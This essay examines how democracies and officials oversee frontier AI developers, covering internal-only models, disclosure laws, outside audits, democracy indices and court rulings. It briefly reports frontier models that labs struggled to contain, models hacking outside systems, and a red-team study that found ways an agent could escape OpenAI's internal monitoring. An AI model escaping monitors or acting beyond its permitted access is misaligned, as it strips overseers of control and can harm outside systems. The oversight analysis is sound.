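In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from criminals who might misuse the models, but it would also leave a few executives with abilities nobody else had. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

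The public sees mostly what the companies publish and what employees leak. On the day the companies signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies now describe risks to investors too. Basu notes that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus. American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose serious risks, but they can do so in general terms without revealing what their latest models can do.

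Officials can see more of what AI developers are doing than voters can. California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can keep these summaries from the public, so voters have to trust officials to act on them. Anthropic also briefed senior federal officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, which gave the government time to protect important computer systems. But only selected partners could use the model, so voters had to rely on what Anthropic and the government told them about it.

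Outside evaluators can sometimes examine AI companies much more closely. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could escape monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, which train models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

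OpenAI fixed a serious gap after outsiders looked, which is good evidence that inspection works. But the company had agreed to let them in. A company can also limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. No American state will require independent audits of frontier developers until Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

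### What the democracy ratings show

Nord and colleagues stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy after an unusually fast decline. The country's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24 percent in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st among 179 countries. Freedom House lowered its score for the United States by only three points, to 81 out of 100, and still rates the country Free. It gives the same rating to Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, the other democracies that matter most to the chip supply.

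The two organizations can agree about events and still produce such different numbers. V-Dem's index heavily weights whether courts and legislatures restrain the executive, and much of the American decline was in those restraints. Freedom House weights all its questions equally, so if a president ignored the legislature and the score for that question fell from 4 to 2, the country would lose only 2 points out of 100. V-Dem's emphasis is more useful for judging the preservation claim, because a leader with powerful AI would be most dangerous if nobody could restrain them.

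Both measures depend on human judgment. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that experts may have become more pessimistic without democracy itself getting much worse. They looked at facts that take less judgment to measure, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline. Their argument is a reason not to read too much into a small change in a score, but it is less reassuring about a large one, because a leader can weaken courts and the press for years before starting to win every election.

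The choice of measure matters in the United States because competitive elections every two years show whether a ruling party can lose, but not how well other institutions limit the president in between. Voters went against the president's party in November 2026, so the country still passes the first test. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the results could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight.

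### How quickly democracies have corrected themselves

Some corrections have come much faster than with earlier technologies. Lin blocked the government's actions against Anthropic 27 days after Trump announced the ban, whereas the secret interception of telegrams lasted thirty years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, after governors and legislators of both parties objected. California passed SB 53 two months later.

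The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and employees of its direct competitors OpenAI and Google. These supporters were free to oppose the president during a war. In China, by contrast, the authorities suspended Lao Dongyan's account for criticizing a digital ID plan.

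But the courts' speed in Anthropic's case is weak evidence of how well they protect people with less money, or people whom the government harms in secret. Anthropic is one of the world's most valuable companies, and the government announced what it was doing on social media. An immigrant whom an officer misidentifies using Mobile Fortify may not know how the mistake happened and may be in another country before a court hears the case.

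South Korea is a stronger example of a democracy resisting a leader. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators climbed fences to get inside and voted within hours to cancel the decree. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, and the country elected a new president in June.

The court's judgment gave some of the credit to citizens who confronted the troops, and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots that carried out every order might have cleared the building before the vote. South Korea's army has a reason to replace soldiers with machines, because it is losing recruits to the country's low birth rate.
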